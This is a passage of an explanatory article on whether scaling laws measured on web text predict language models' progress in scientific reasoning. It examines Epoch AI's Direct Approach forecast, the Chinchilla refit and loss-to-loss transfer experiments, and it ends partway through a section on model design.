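# Do scaling laws from internet text carry over to scientific reasoning?

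## Scaling laws, and what "scientific reasoning" could mean

In research on language models, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of text it trains on, or the computation its training takes. The best-known scaling laws describe how well models predict the next piece of text, and researchers measured them mostly on text from the web. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, used one of these laws to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could do scientific research. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* warns that the law "only applies to the model and dataset used in that paper". A companion post, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, adds that a law derived from internet data may be a poor guide to how hard scientific reasoning is to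 learn.

The warning is about the assumption that a scaling law measured on internet text also describes progress in scientific reasoning (the transfer assumption). Whether it holds depends on what the law measures and on which of several quite different abilities "scientific reasoning" refers to.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one, on average about three quarters of an English word. Suppose the text so far is "Water consists of hydrogen and", and the next word is "oxygen". A model that gave "oxygen" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of ln(1/0.9), about 0.11, on that token, while a model that gave it 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. The cross-entropy loss, usually shortened to "loss", is the average of this number over a large body of text, and a lower loss means better prediction.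 During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) to reduce the loss.

Loss never reaches zero on natural text, because writers have choices about what to write next. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) splits the expected loss into the entropy of language, which no model can get below, and an excess due to the model's shortcomings. A loss figure alone does not show how large each part is.

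The average also gives a comma the same weight as the final number in a calculation. Much of a chemistry paper is ordinary English, and a model can improve on that part without getting better at chemistry.

### The Kaplan and Hoffmann laws

The earlier of the two standard laws came from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts. Loss fell as a power law in model size, and each doubling of the number of parameters multiplied it by about 0.95. The exponent for computation was about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in computation, allocated optimally, lowered loss by roughly 11 percent.

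Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor of that kind of text, and Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy mentioned above. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. These two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks with scale at a rate set by the exponents α and β. The published fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

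The training text was 55 percent web pages, 30 percent books, 10 percent news, 4 percent code and 1 percent Wikipedia. Web pages and books contain some science, but the mix had no separate portion of scientific papers.

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how to divide a fixed budget of computation between a larger model and more text, not to forecast performance on science. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any increase on model size, but the new results supported increasing size and text in equal proportion. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same amount of computation as an older model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion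 tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every task.

The formula has held up better than its original constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart, refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original team confirmed that its constants differed because its fitting procedure had stopped too early. The correction matters mainly for the reducible loss. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, the original constants (before rounding) give a total loss of 1.92 and the refitted ones 1.97, but the reducible loss drops from about 0.23 to about 0.16. With the refitted constants, a model ten times larger trained on ten times the text, and so using a hundred times the computation, would have a reducible loss of about 0.07, while the total would fall by less than 5 percent.

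The constants also depend on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula on C4, a different web dataset, with the two exponents forced to be equal, and got 0.35 for both and about 1.87 for E. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their budget experiment on C4 and on computer code, and found each time that model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate. So their advice on dividing a budget held for different text, but the transfer assumption also concerns how far and how fast the loss falls.

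Results differ on how well the law predicts the loss of models larger than those used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the Hoffmann formula fits its own data well but becomes less accurate as the gap in computation between the fitted and predicted models widens. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a simpler formula to its own training runs, which had used 10,000 times less computation. However, it measured that loss on its internal computer code, not on web pages or papers. There is also no settled theory of where the trend should end, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes even the question of why cross-entropy follows a power law as still open.

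### Four abilities under one name

People use "scientific reasoning" for at least four things.

- **Recalling facts**, such as which part of a cell produces most of its energy. The AP Biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit, is largely a test of this.
- **Solving set problems**, where somebody already knows the answer and the work lies in getting there. An example is the qualifying exam for the US chemistry olympiad; GPQA, a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions in the sciences, also belongs mostly here.
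- **Making a judgement inside a research project**: which experiment to run next, or whether an odd reading is a discovery or a faulty instrument. One can test this by asking, before anyone runs them, which of two planned experiments will work.
- **Finding something new.** Here the test is an open problem, with a proof or a laboratory measurement to settle whether the answer is right.

Scaling laws for text prediction connect most naturally to recall, since a model that has absorbed more facts will predict more sentences that contain them. Their connection to discovery is much looser. One reader, commenting on the 2023 forecast under *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, objected that significant new papers go beyond all previous ones, so a model that imitates existing papers very well might only restate what is already known. The forecast's companion post acknowledges that research also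 involves proposing hypotheses, devising experiments and collecting data, but argues that a high-quality paper is normally the end product of all those steps.

### The chain from computation to research

The transfer assumption packs four claims into one:

1. More training computation lowers loss on internet text.
2. Lower loss on internet text goes with lower loss on scientific text.
3. Lower loss on scientific text brings better answers to scientific questions.
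4. Better answers to scientific questions indicate an ability to do research.

Each of these claims can hold or fail without the others. The published laws cover only the claim about internet text, so the other claims need their own evidence. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that scaling laws in their original form concern accuracy on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

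A reader of the companion post asked what would happen if AI companies had already used nearly all the scientific papers they could get. Further training on unrelated text might then keep lowering the average loss without improving the models at science. Hoffmann and colleagues published figures showing that loss on web text and loss on scientific text can be only loosely related across models from different developers. On a sample of general web pages, Chinchilla and Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model from another company, had almost the same loss, at 0.667 and 0.669 bits per byte (a measure that allows for different tokens). Chinchilla had a clearly lower loss on arXiv preprints, 0.627 to 0.680, and its lead was larger still on biomedical papers. Jurassic-1 had the lower loss on a set of mathematics exercises, 1.037 to 1.111. But the models differed in their training data as well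 as their scale, so this comparison cannot show what happens when one developer scales up one recipe.

Lower loss does not necessarily mean better answers either. Chinchilla had lower loss than Gopher on every kind of text in that comparison, including arXiv papers and biomedical abstracts. It also scored higher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, but lower on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Overall, this supports a link between lower loss and better answers, and the four exceptions could be noise. But two of them are subjects where reasoning matters most, which weakens that support a little.

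Small changes in loss can also have large effects on answers. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* calculates this for a task that needs 1,000 correct steps in a row. If each step is 99.9 percent reliable, the task succeeds 37 percent of the time; at 99.99 percent, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that errors occur at random. If the failures all come from one missing skill, a slightly better average will not help much. Either way, a smooth curve for loss does not imply a smooth curve for scores on a downstream task, meaning a test of an ability other than text prediction.

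Exam results can do least to settle the last claim, from answers to research. Kearns notes that AI researchers tend to report benchmark scores as if they were the ability itself, although a model may have seen the questions in training, and even a paraphrase can shift its score. When OpenAI's model o1 outscored experts with doctorates on GPQA, the company likewise cautioned in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

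Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different claims. Training experiments can track loss on both web text and scientific papers, and check whether answers to scientific questions improve as loss falls. Comparisons of published models mostly relate general scores to scientific ones and leave out loss, so they can show that the two rise together but not why. Only research tasks and actual discoveries test whether a model that gives good answers can also do science.

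### GPT-4-era models and reasoning training

"GPT-4-era" here means models released from March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, until September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. These models owed their abilities mainly to pretraining. GPT-4 was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model toward answers that people rate highly, but OpenAI found that this made almost no difference to exam performance. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model (the model after pretraining alone) averaged 73.7 percent, and the finished model averaged 74.0 percent.

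The GPT-4 era is therefore the best place to look for the effects of pretraining, though an imperfect one. OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training computation, so nobody outside the company can place it on the Hoffmann curve. The company also mixed part of a school-mathematics benchmark's training set into the pretraining data, and this material is quite different from ordinary web text.

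o1 added reasoning training: reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching correct answers after writing out long working. On AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematics students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had solved 12 percent of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74 percent. Its accuracy rose with more of this training, and also with more time spent on each answer. These are scaling trends as well, but of another kind, and OpenAI noted that the constraints on them "differ substantially" from those on pretraining. *o1 a technical primer* puts the contrast neatly: the original laws tell developers how to turn training computation into better predictions, the newer ones how to turn computation at the time of answering into better decisions.

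Before September 2024, more pretraining was the main explanation for a new model's higher score on a chemistry exam. Since then, the same rise may come from reasoning training, and it would be a mistake to credit it to falling loss on internet text. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) presented the model as the company's largest yet, improved by scaling up pretraining "without reasoning". Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, observed that o1 was still better on most problems. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) reported his conclusion that pretraining was no longer the best use of computation that year, though he added that it "isn't dead".

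Reasoning models still begin with pretraining. OpenAI's Mark Chen told Big Technology that a model needs knowledge to build reasoning on and cannot learn to reason from scratch. A reasoning model's science score therefore depends on both pretraining and the reasoning training that follows, and separating their effects requires a comparison that uses the same base model.

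## The theoretical argument: from predicting papers to doing science

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but we can't tell from a loss of 1.8 or 1.7 whether the model can do research. To forecast AI scientists from such a law, we need to know what loss an AI scientist would have. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a way to work this out, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. They offered it as an alternative to forecasts based on the human brain. The most influential of those forecasts left the training requirement uncertain by more than 20 orders of magnitude.

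The method uses a hypothetical judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a human expert or a model wrote it. The better the model, the more text the judge needs. If the judge still cannot tell after reading a whole scientific paper, the model counts under this method as competent at writing papers, and so at the research that goes into them.

### How many tokens a judge needs

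Let p stand for the probabilities with which human experts choose each next token, and q for the model's probabilities. The model's average loss on human text is then the sum of two parts:

L = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy, which corresponds to the irreducible loss E in the Hoffmann formula. D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra surprise from using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. It is zero only when the two match. The reducible loss, L − E, is therefore an estimate of the divergence per token.

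The divergence is also the rate at which a judge gathers evidence that a human, rather than the model, wrote a text. Suppose the text so far is "We thank the anonymous", and the next word is "reviewers". If human authors would continue this way with probability 0.9 and the model with probability 0.7, the word multiplies the odds of a human author by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. The natural logarithm of that factor is 0.25. Words that lower the odds contribute negative logarithms. The judge adds up the logarithms, which average D(p‖q) per token over human-written text.

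An ideal judge, who knows both p and q, starts at even odds and stops at 90 percent confidence, which means odds of 9 to 1 in either direction. The logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. One time in ten the judge will stop on the wrong side, so the average evidence for the truth at the end is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76. Dividing this by the evidence per token gives the expected reading length:

tokens needed ≈ 1.76 / (L − E)

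Halving the reducible loss therefore doubles the length of text over which the model can pass. The mathematics comes from sequential testing, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

Real judges do not know p and q, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the reading length by a "slowdown" factor. The factor can describe a person who draws too weak a conclusion from every token or one who notices only a fraction of the evidence, because the two are equivalent on average. Epoch AI took its value for this factor from an internal poll, which had a median of 53.1 and 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290.

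The report's last step is to assume that "indistinguishability implies competence". In its chess example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, and hardly any game lasts that long, the program must play about as well as a grandmaster. For science, Epoch AI used the length of a typical paper, which is about 5,600 tokens (8.4 pages of 500 words).

### What the transfer assumption is worth

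Chinchilla's published constants, as rounded, give it a reducible loss of about 0.25 (0.23 unrounded), of which 0.08 comes from its limited size and 0.16 from its limited data. An ideal judge would reach 90 percent confidence after about 7 tokens. A judge 53 times slower would need about 380, or a few paragraphs. To keep the slower judge below 90 percent confidence for 5,600 tokens, a model would need a reducible loss of about 0.017, roughly 15 times lower than Chinchilla's.

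Cutting Chinchilla's reducible loss by a factor of 15 would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Under the formula, if a developer divides computation optimally between model size and training text, the reducible loss falls as computation to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is −0.154. A 15-fold cut therefore takes 15^(1/0.154), or about 40 million, times the roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP used to train Chinchilla. The largest training run when Epoch AI made its forecast used on the order of 10^25 FLOP.

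The answer is sensitive to the required drop in loss, because any error in that drop is raised to the power of 1/0.154, or about 6.5. The table shows how much the answer changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed.

| Change to the worked example | FLOP needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^31 |
| The exponent for scientific text is 0.12 | 3 × 10^33 |
| The exponent for scientific text is 0.20 | 4 × 10^29 |
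| Chinchilla's reducible loss is twice as high on papers | 2 × 10^33 |
| The 2024 refit replaces the original constants | 1 to 2 × 10^29 |
| The judge is 10 times slower than ideal instead of 53 | 1 × 10^36 |
| The model must pass for 21,000 tokens instead of 5,600 | 1 × 10^35 |

The two exponents for science, 0.12 and 0.20, are illustrative but not extreme. Epoch AI gave α and β a standard deviation of 0.05 each. Lowering both by that much gives a computation exponent of 0.13, and raising both gives 0.18. The computation requirement differs by a factor of about 8,000 between exponents of 0.12 and 0.20. Assuming that the web exponent carries over to science reduces that range to a single number.

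The reducible part of the loss, meaning its excess over the entropy of the text, also matters. Formulas and gene names might make scientific text harder to predict than web text for people and models alike. That would raise the entropy, which cancels out of the calculation. But if a web-trained model's reducible loss is twice as high on papers as on web pages, the requirement rises about 90-fold, even with the same exponent.

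Epoch AI's page gives A as 306, but Hoffmann and colleagues published 406.4. This looks like a typing error, and it would only lower the answer from about 2 × 10^31 to 1 × 10^31.

The refit by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues matters far more. It lowers Chinchilla's reducible loss and raises the computation exponent to about 0.18, which together cut the requirement by a factor of more than a hundred. The refit uses the same set of training runs and corrects the law for web text, so the answer was uncertain by two orders of magnitude even without asking whether the law applies to science. The forecaster Nuño Sempere had already pointed to the formula's many adjustable constants in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, where he recalled the old joke about fitting an elephant with four parameters.

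In *Now THIS is forecasting*, the research group Convergence Analysis ran the refitted constants through a version of Epoch's code, which draws the slowdown and the required length from wide distributions. The median compute requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP.

Still, the judge is a bigger source of uncertainty than the exponent. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, estimated the slowdown from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. Players guessed right 60 to 70 percent of the time after reading an estimated 30 to 50 tokens. Liu compared this with how well an ideal judge should do against GPT-4 and got a slowdown of 5 to 14. The comparison is rough because the game used several models and GPT-4's place on the Hoffmann curve is a guess, but it is at least based on people's behavior. A slowdown of 10 makes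 the requirement in the worked example about 50,000 times larger.

### An upper bound that turned into an estimate

Barnett and Besiroglu present their result as an upper bound on the computation needed. A model that is indistinguishable from a scientist must be able to do what the scientist does, but a model can be very good at something without resembling a human. Their example is a program that plays excellent Go in a recognizably inhuman style. A model that imitates papers perfectly also has to learn their authors' hedging habits, favorite citations and clumsy transitions, none of which is needed to make discoveries. If developers can train a competent model more efficiently, they will need less computation than the Direct Approach implies.

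Epoch AI rightly calls the bound "soft". It limits what a developer would need if the scaling law holds for the relevant text and continues to hold over many more orders of magnitude. If the exponent for science were 0.12, the real ceiling would be more than a hundred times higher than the web law implies. The bound therefore allows for better methods, but not for the possibility that the web law fails to transfer to science.

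Epoch AI later turned its upper bound into a forecast by multiplying the number of orders of magnitude between 10^25 FLOP and each estimate by five sevenths. A requirement of 10^32 FLOP, for example, became 10^30. Epoch chose this ratio by judgement, without measuring how loose the bound is. Barnett had earlier said he considered 10^40 FLOP a reasonable hard upper bound, and his central estimate was between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP using 2022 algorithms.

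*Will scaling work?* (2023), by the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, is written as a debate between a believer and a skeptic. The skeptic says that even rough scaling curves imply "we'll need 1e35 FLOPs" (10^35) for an AI able to write a scientific paper. A footnote describes this as the amount that seems necessary for a manuscript-length text indistinguishable from a human's. As the table shows, the Direct Approach gives about 10^35 for 21,000 tokens, which was the middle of Epoch's range for the required length and is nearly four times the length of an average paper. The number is a sensible reading of the Direct Approach, but the skeptic treats a ceiling on the compute for one method as the amount that a scientist-level AI needs.

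Whether 10^35 FLOP is a requirement or an upper bound matters for the argument that Patel's skeptic builds on that figure. A training run of that size would need about 100,000 times more text than seemed to be available, and a billion times more computation than the biggest models of the time had used. If 10^35 is a requirement, pretraining will run out of text long before it produces a model that can do science, but if it is an upper bound, the shortage shows only that imitation alone will not produce one.

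Patel's believer also argued that once a model gets hard problems right some of the time, developers can reward the successes and train on them. The skeptic replied that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could raise a model's underlying abilities. Less than a year later, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning. Patel himself gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce human-level AI by 2040.

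### The case for extending the law to science

Epoch AI repeated the warning about internet data in its forecast and called its parameter values "highly speculative guesses". It still used the constants from internet data because it had no others.

According to Convergence Analysis, Epoch saw no reason why the scaling relationship would not extend to scientific text. In the questions and answers in its original post, Epoch also defended paper-writing as the right test, arguing that producing papers is "the hardest bottleneck" in automating science. Barnett and Besiroglu added that power laws also fit kinds of data other than text.

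This argument is a fair reason to expect *some* power law on scientific papers. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the constants are the same, and the worked example depends on those constants. The exponent could be 0.12 instead of 0.154, for example, and the relationship would still be a power law.

Training only on scientific papers would let researchers measure a scaling law for them directly, but only for small models, because there are too few papers to train a model at the scale the forecast requires. Under the Hoffmann formula, the best use of 2 × 10^31 FLOP requires about 4 × 10^16 tokens of training text. Epoch AI's figure for the length of a paper, 5,600 tokens, comes from a study of 120 million papers, which at that length would contain about 7 × 10^11 tokens. The training run would need some 60,000 times as much. Nearly all of its text would have to come from elsewhere,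 so the Direct Approach needs non-scientific text to keep improving the prediction of scientific text up to the full scale of the run.

This strengthens the earlier worry that extra web data might lower the average loss without helping science. Suppose papers make up 2 percent of the training mix, and the reducible loss starts out equal on papers and on everything else. Halving it on everything else lowers the average reducible loss by 49 percent, even if the loss on papers doesn't change. The average would then almost exactly match the forecast, but the model would be no better at science. Loss on papers could also fall faster than the average if skills learned from code or textbooks carry over especially well, and the average loss alone wouldn't show which had happened.

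### What a judge of papers can miss

Even a perfect scaling law for scientific text would leave open whether a model that can write papers can also do science, and most of the objections concern that question.

Barnett agreed that it was a good objection that a model of past papers might only restate them rather than make new discoveries. He replied that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, not how hard it is to copy a particular set of texts. Models of the time could already write poems that nobody had written before. A model that has learned p can likewise produce papers that were not in its training data, which answers the crude version of the objection. It does not fully answer Sempere, who asked whether p covers the texts that exist, those that people will write, or those that they could write. Developers measure loss on papers that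 already exist. A model could predict last year's papers almost perfectly because it has learned last year's ideas, yet fail to predict what next year's papers will be about.

The slow judge makes this worse. In the worked example, the model passes when its reducible loss is about 0.017 per token. Over 5,600 tokens that adds up to 93 units of logarithmic evidence, enough for an ideal judge to put the odds against the model at more than 10^40 to 1, but the human judge misses nearly all of it. If the model gives a probability of one in a thousand to a step that a human expert would almost certainly take, that adds 6.9 units. A model could fail at 13 such steps in every paper and stay within the 93 units.

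Whether this matters depends on what the judge overlooks. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a picture that an ideal judge might identify as machine-made from one odd pixel, which a person would miss. Competence does follow if the 93 units consist of similarly trivial flaws, such as slightly unusual punctuation, but not if they include reasoning errors that take a specialist weeks to find. A single slowdown factor does not distinguish between these cases. Sempere also disliked this part of the model, and suspected that people sometimes read evidence as pointing in the wrong direction, rather than always moving in the right direction too slowly. He also pointed to models whose output is nearly flawless except for an occasional obvious mistake, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures of the time. Such mistakes would undermine a calculation that assumes a set amount of evidence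 per token.

Another objection is that science requires looking at the world. A chemist reports a yield of 62 percent because that is what the experiment produced. Nobody could have predicted the exact figure from earlier papers, so the Direct Approach counts it as entropy and does not penalize a model for inventing a plausible 58. A judge who only reads will not catch this. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge to be arbitrarily strong, with tools and unlimited time, and such a judge could repeat the experiment. But then the evidence no longer comes from the tokens alone, and the loss no longer determines how much text the judge needs.

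Barnett largely conceded the point. He said that his main aim was to predict when language models could reason reliably at a human level over long stretches, and he called it "questionable" to assume that such models would immediately have a large scientific or economic effect. This is a reasonable but substantial retreat from predicting automated science. The argument is then strongest for fields where a paper contains its own evidence, as a mathematical proof does, and weakest for fields where the evidence is in a laboratory.

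The remaining, more technical objection is that the derivation assumes language is stationary and ergodic so that it can treat a long text as a steady supply of evidence. In Liu's explanation, a speaker is ergodic if the averages over any long enough stretch of their speech match those of everything they could say. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that natural language is not like this, because a word can depend on others arbitrarily far back, and they make the assumption for simplicity.

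In a scientific paper, the conclusion has to fit the data, and the data have to fit the method. A model might write each paragraph very well and still contradict itself ten pages later, so the evidence distinguishing it from a human author would be concentrated near the end instead of building up steadily. Predicting a paper also differs from writing one, because loss measures how well a model continues human text, while a model writing a paper has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Liu treats the divergences measured on human text and on the model's own text as approximately equal once the model is close enough to the human. That is plausible in the limit but harder to justify for a model that is not yet that close.

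Barnett and Besiroglu suggested testing the method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go by comparing the predicted ceiling with the computation that developers had needed. They also designed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word until they were 90 percent sure who wrote it. Neither test would settle the question about science, but the experiment would reduce the largest uncertainty in the table.

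### The forecasts so far

Epoch AI used projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to turn a computation requirement into a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Transformative AI means AI that would bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Epoch AI expected this change to come mainly through automated science.

The published dates vary considerably. The earliest comparison is Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute. It reran the 2023 model with predictions from a forecasting tournament. The tournament's participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in such contests.

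| Version of the model | Median year | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's 2023 inputs, in Hadshar | 2036 | 70% |
| Experts' inputs, in Hadshar | 2052 | 49% |
| Superforecasters' inputs, in Hadshar | 2065 | 38% |
| Epoch's code with the Hoffmann constants, run by Convergence Analysis | 2054 | 43% |
| Epoch's code with the 2024 refit, run by Convergence Analysis | 2044 | 62% |
| Forecast on the page of Epoch AI | 2029 | 85% |

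Convergence Analysis also reported a median of 2033 from Epoch's interactive model in May 2024. The dates moved earlier partly because Epoch revised the model. In July 2023 it began adjusting for the requirement being an upper bound, and in October it raised its estimates of spending growth and algorithmic progress.

Every version in the table uses a law fitted to web text, so hardly any of this spread comes from disagreement about whether science follows that law. Hadshar traces the gap between Epoch and the tournament mainly to spending. Epoch expected the cost of the largest training runs to grow by 34 to 91 percent a year, and the superforecasters expected 6 to 11 percent. The choice of judge also affects the forecast. When Convergence Analysis assumed that people are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge, the median moved from 2033 to 2076, and when it required the model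 to pass for ten times as long, the median moved to 2057.

The tournament participants did not believe the model's output. With their own inputs, the model gave a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070 for the superforecasters and 65 percent for the experts. When asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance at under 4 percent and the experts put it at 16 percent.

As of December 2026, none of the median dates has arrived. Epoch AI's latest version gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2025. It had not arrived by then, and still has not, under the tournament's definition, which required the world economy to grow by more than 15 percent in a year. Because the forecast gave only a 10 percent chance, this is no evidence against it. The lack of an economic transformation also does not show that AI cannot do science, and AI systems have proved mathematical results that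 had been open for decades.

Those results probably took much less computation than the worked example implies. If the largest training run had grown tenfold every year since 2023, it would have reached about 10^28 FLOP by 2026. With algorithmic progress at Epoch's baseline rate, that would be equivalent to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is a hundredth of the 2 × 10^31 in the worked example but close to the figure from the refit. This is consistent with the Direct Approach, which gives an upper bound. But the models behind the recent proofs also had reasoning training, which the Direct Approach leaves out, so we can't infer the exponent for scientific text from their success.

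## Training experiments: does loss on scientific text follow loss on web text?

The claim that lower loss on internet text goes with lower loss on scientific text is the easiest part of the transfer assumption to test. Researchers can train a family of models on one kind of text, measure their loss on another kind, and check whether both losses fall together. Having one team train all the models avoids the differences between companies' training recipes that confused the comparison of Chinchilla with Jurassic-1.

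### A constant offset

In a test like this in 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained models only on WebText2, then measured loss on Wikipedia, two collections of books, and Common Crawl, a large crawl of the web. On all of these, loss fell as a power law in model size, with nearly the same exponent as on WebText2. They described the gap between the curves as a "roughly constant offset", though it grew very slowly with model size. A model's loss on the other texts seemed to depend only on its loss on WebText2. If a large model partway through training and a smaller one at the end of training did equally well on WebText2, they also did about equally well on the other texts.

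If this were also true of scientific text, forecasters could predict loss on it by adding a constant to the web scaling law. For example, if loss on papers were always 0.3 higher than loss on web pages, it would fall from 2.8 to 2.6 when loss on web pages fell from 2.5 to 2.3.

Any part of the 0.3 offset that comes from extra entropy is harmless, because it cancels out of the Direct Approach. But part of the offset may be a penalty for training on the wrong text, and that penalty might remain even in a larger model trained on the same web pages. If 0.1 of the offset were a permanent penalty, the Direct Approach would fail at any scale. An ideal judge would need only about 18 tokens to reach 90 percent confidence, and a judge 53 times slower would need about 930, far fewer than the 5,600 in a typical paper.

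Kaplan and colleagues trained no models on the other texts, so they could not separate entropy from penalty. They also did not test scientific papers, so their result supports the transfer assumption only by analogy with books and Wikipedia.

### Translating one law into another

In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues replaced the constant offset with a more flexible curve. They trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six datasets. StarCoder is computer code, and ProofPile 2 combines arXiv papers with mathematical web pages and mathematical code. The other four are mostly general text, including FineWeb-Edu, which consists of web pages selected for educational value.

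They then paired models that had the same number of parameters and had trained on the same number of tokens, but from different datasets. The two losses in each pair fitted a shifted power law:

L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and E₀ are the loss and irreducible loss on one dataset, and L₁ and E₁ are those on the other. The formula relates the two reducible losses, L₀ − E₀ and L₁ − E₁. The exponent κ is how fast one shrinks relative to the other. If κ is 1, halving the reducible loss on web text also halves it on scientific text. The scientific loss falls by more than half if κ is above 1 and by less than half if κ is below 1. K sets the size of one reducible loss relative to the other.

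In an invented example, web text has an irreducible loss of 1.8, scientific text has one of 1.5, and K is 0.8. More computation lowers the loss on web text from 2.2 to 1.9, so the reducible part falls from 0.4 to 0.1. With κ = 1, the reducible loss on scientific text also falls by a factor of four, from 0.32 to 0.08. With κ = 0.8 it falls by a factor of about three, from 0.38 to 0.13, and with κ = 1.2 by a factor of about five, from 0.27 to 0.05.

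The computation exponent for the second dataset is the exponent for the first multiplied by κ. The exponents of 0.12 and 0.20 in the worked example of the Direct Approach correspond to κ values of about 0.8 and 1.3. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a narrower range across their datasets, from 0.88 to 1.13, and both extremes came from pairing code with general text. If nothing else in the worked example changes, the requirement for this range is between about 3 × 10^30 and 3 × 10^32 FLOP. This factor of 80 is large, but far smaller than the factor of 8,000 between the requirements for exponents of 0.12 and 0.20.

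The comparison between FineWeb-Edu and ProofPile 2 is the experiment's closest match to moving from web text to science. κ was 1.07 and K was 0.60, so the reducible loss on mathematical text was smaller and fell slightly faster. If a model had a reducible loss of 0.25 on web pages, the paired model would have a reducible loss of about 0.14 on ProofPile 2. Using these values of κ and K in the worked example would cut the requirement by a factor of about a hundred.

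Treating this as a better forecast would be a mistake. The models used for the fit were trained with at most 5 × 10^19 FLOP. The curves also predicted the loss of larger models trained with 20 times as much compute, but the worked example extrapolates ten orders of magnitude further. The fit also depends on estimates of the irreducible losses, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues call fundamentally difficult to make. ProofPile 2 is also an unusual proxy for scientific text. About a fifth of it is code, and the fit for StarCoder gave similar values (1.10 and 0.63), so the regularity of code and formula markup may explain much of the result. Loss on biology or chemistry papers may not follow the same pattern.

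Still, the method provides a way to adjust the web constants for other text, which Epoch AI lacked. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used the existing law for FineWeb-Edu and only eight small models trained on ProofPile 2 to recover nearly the same law that 88 models gave. A web law can thus carry over to other text if someone trains a few models on that text to measure the conversion.

These results are for models tested on the same kind of text they were trained on. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested models on text from a different dataset, as Kaplan and colleagues had done, a curve of the same shape usually fitted, but with a different floor. This floor is the loss that even an ideal model would have on the new text after unlimited training on the old. It can be well above the irreducible loss of the new text, even for datasets as similar as SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus, two broad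 mixtures, and the gap is a permanent penalty for training on different text. The curves from English text to code also flattened, so further reductions in loss on English brought smaller and smaller reductions in loss on code. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that Kaplan and colleagues got a simpler result because they looked only at books and Wikipedia and assumed a straight line.

### Which choices move the curve

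In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested whether the relation between two losses changes with model design. If it changed with every new design, a forecast for science would soon be out of date. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, and changed one feature at a time to see whether the new models stayed on the old loss-to-loss curve.

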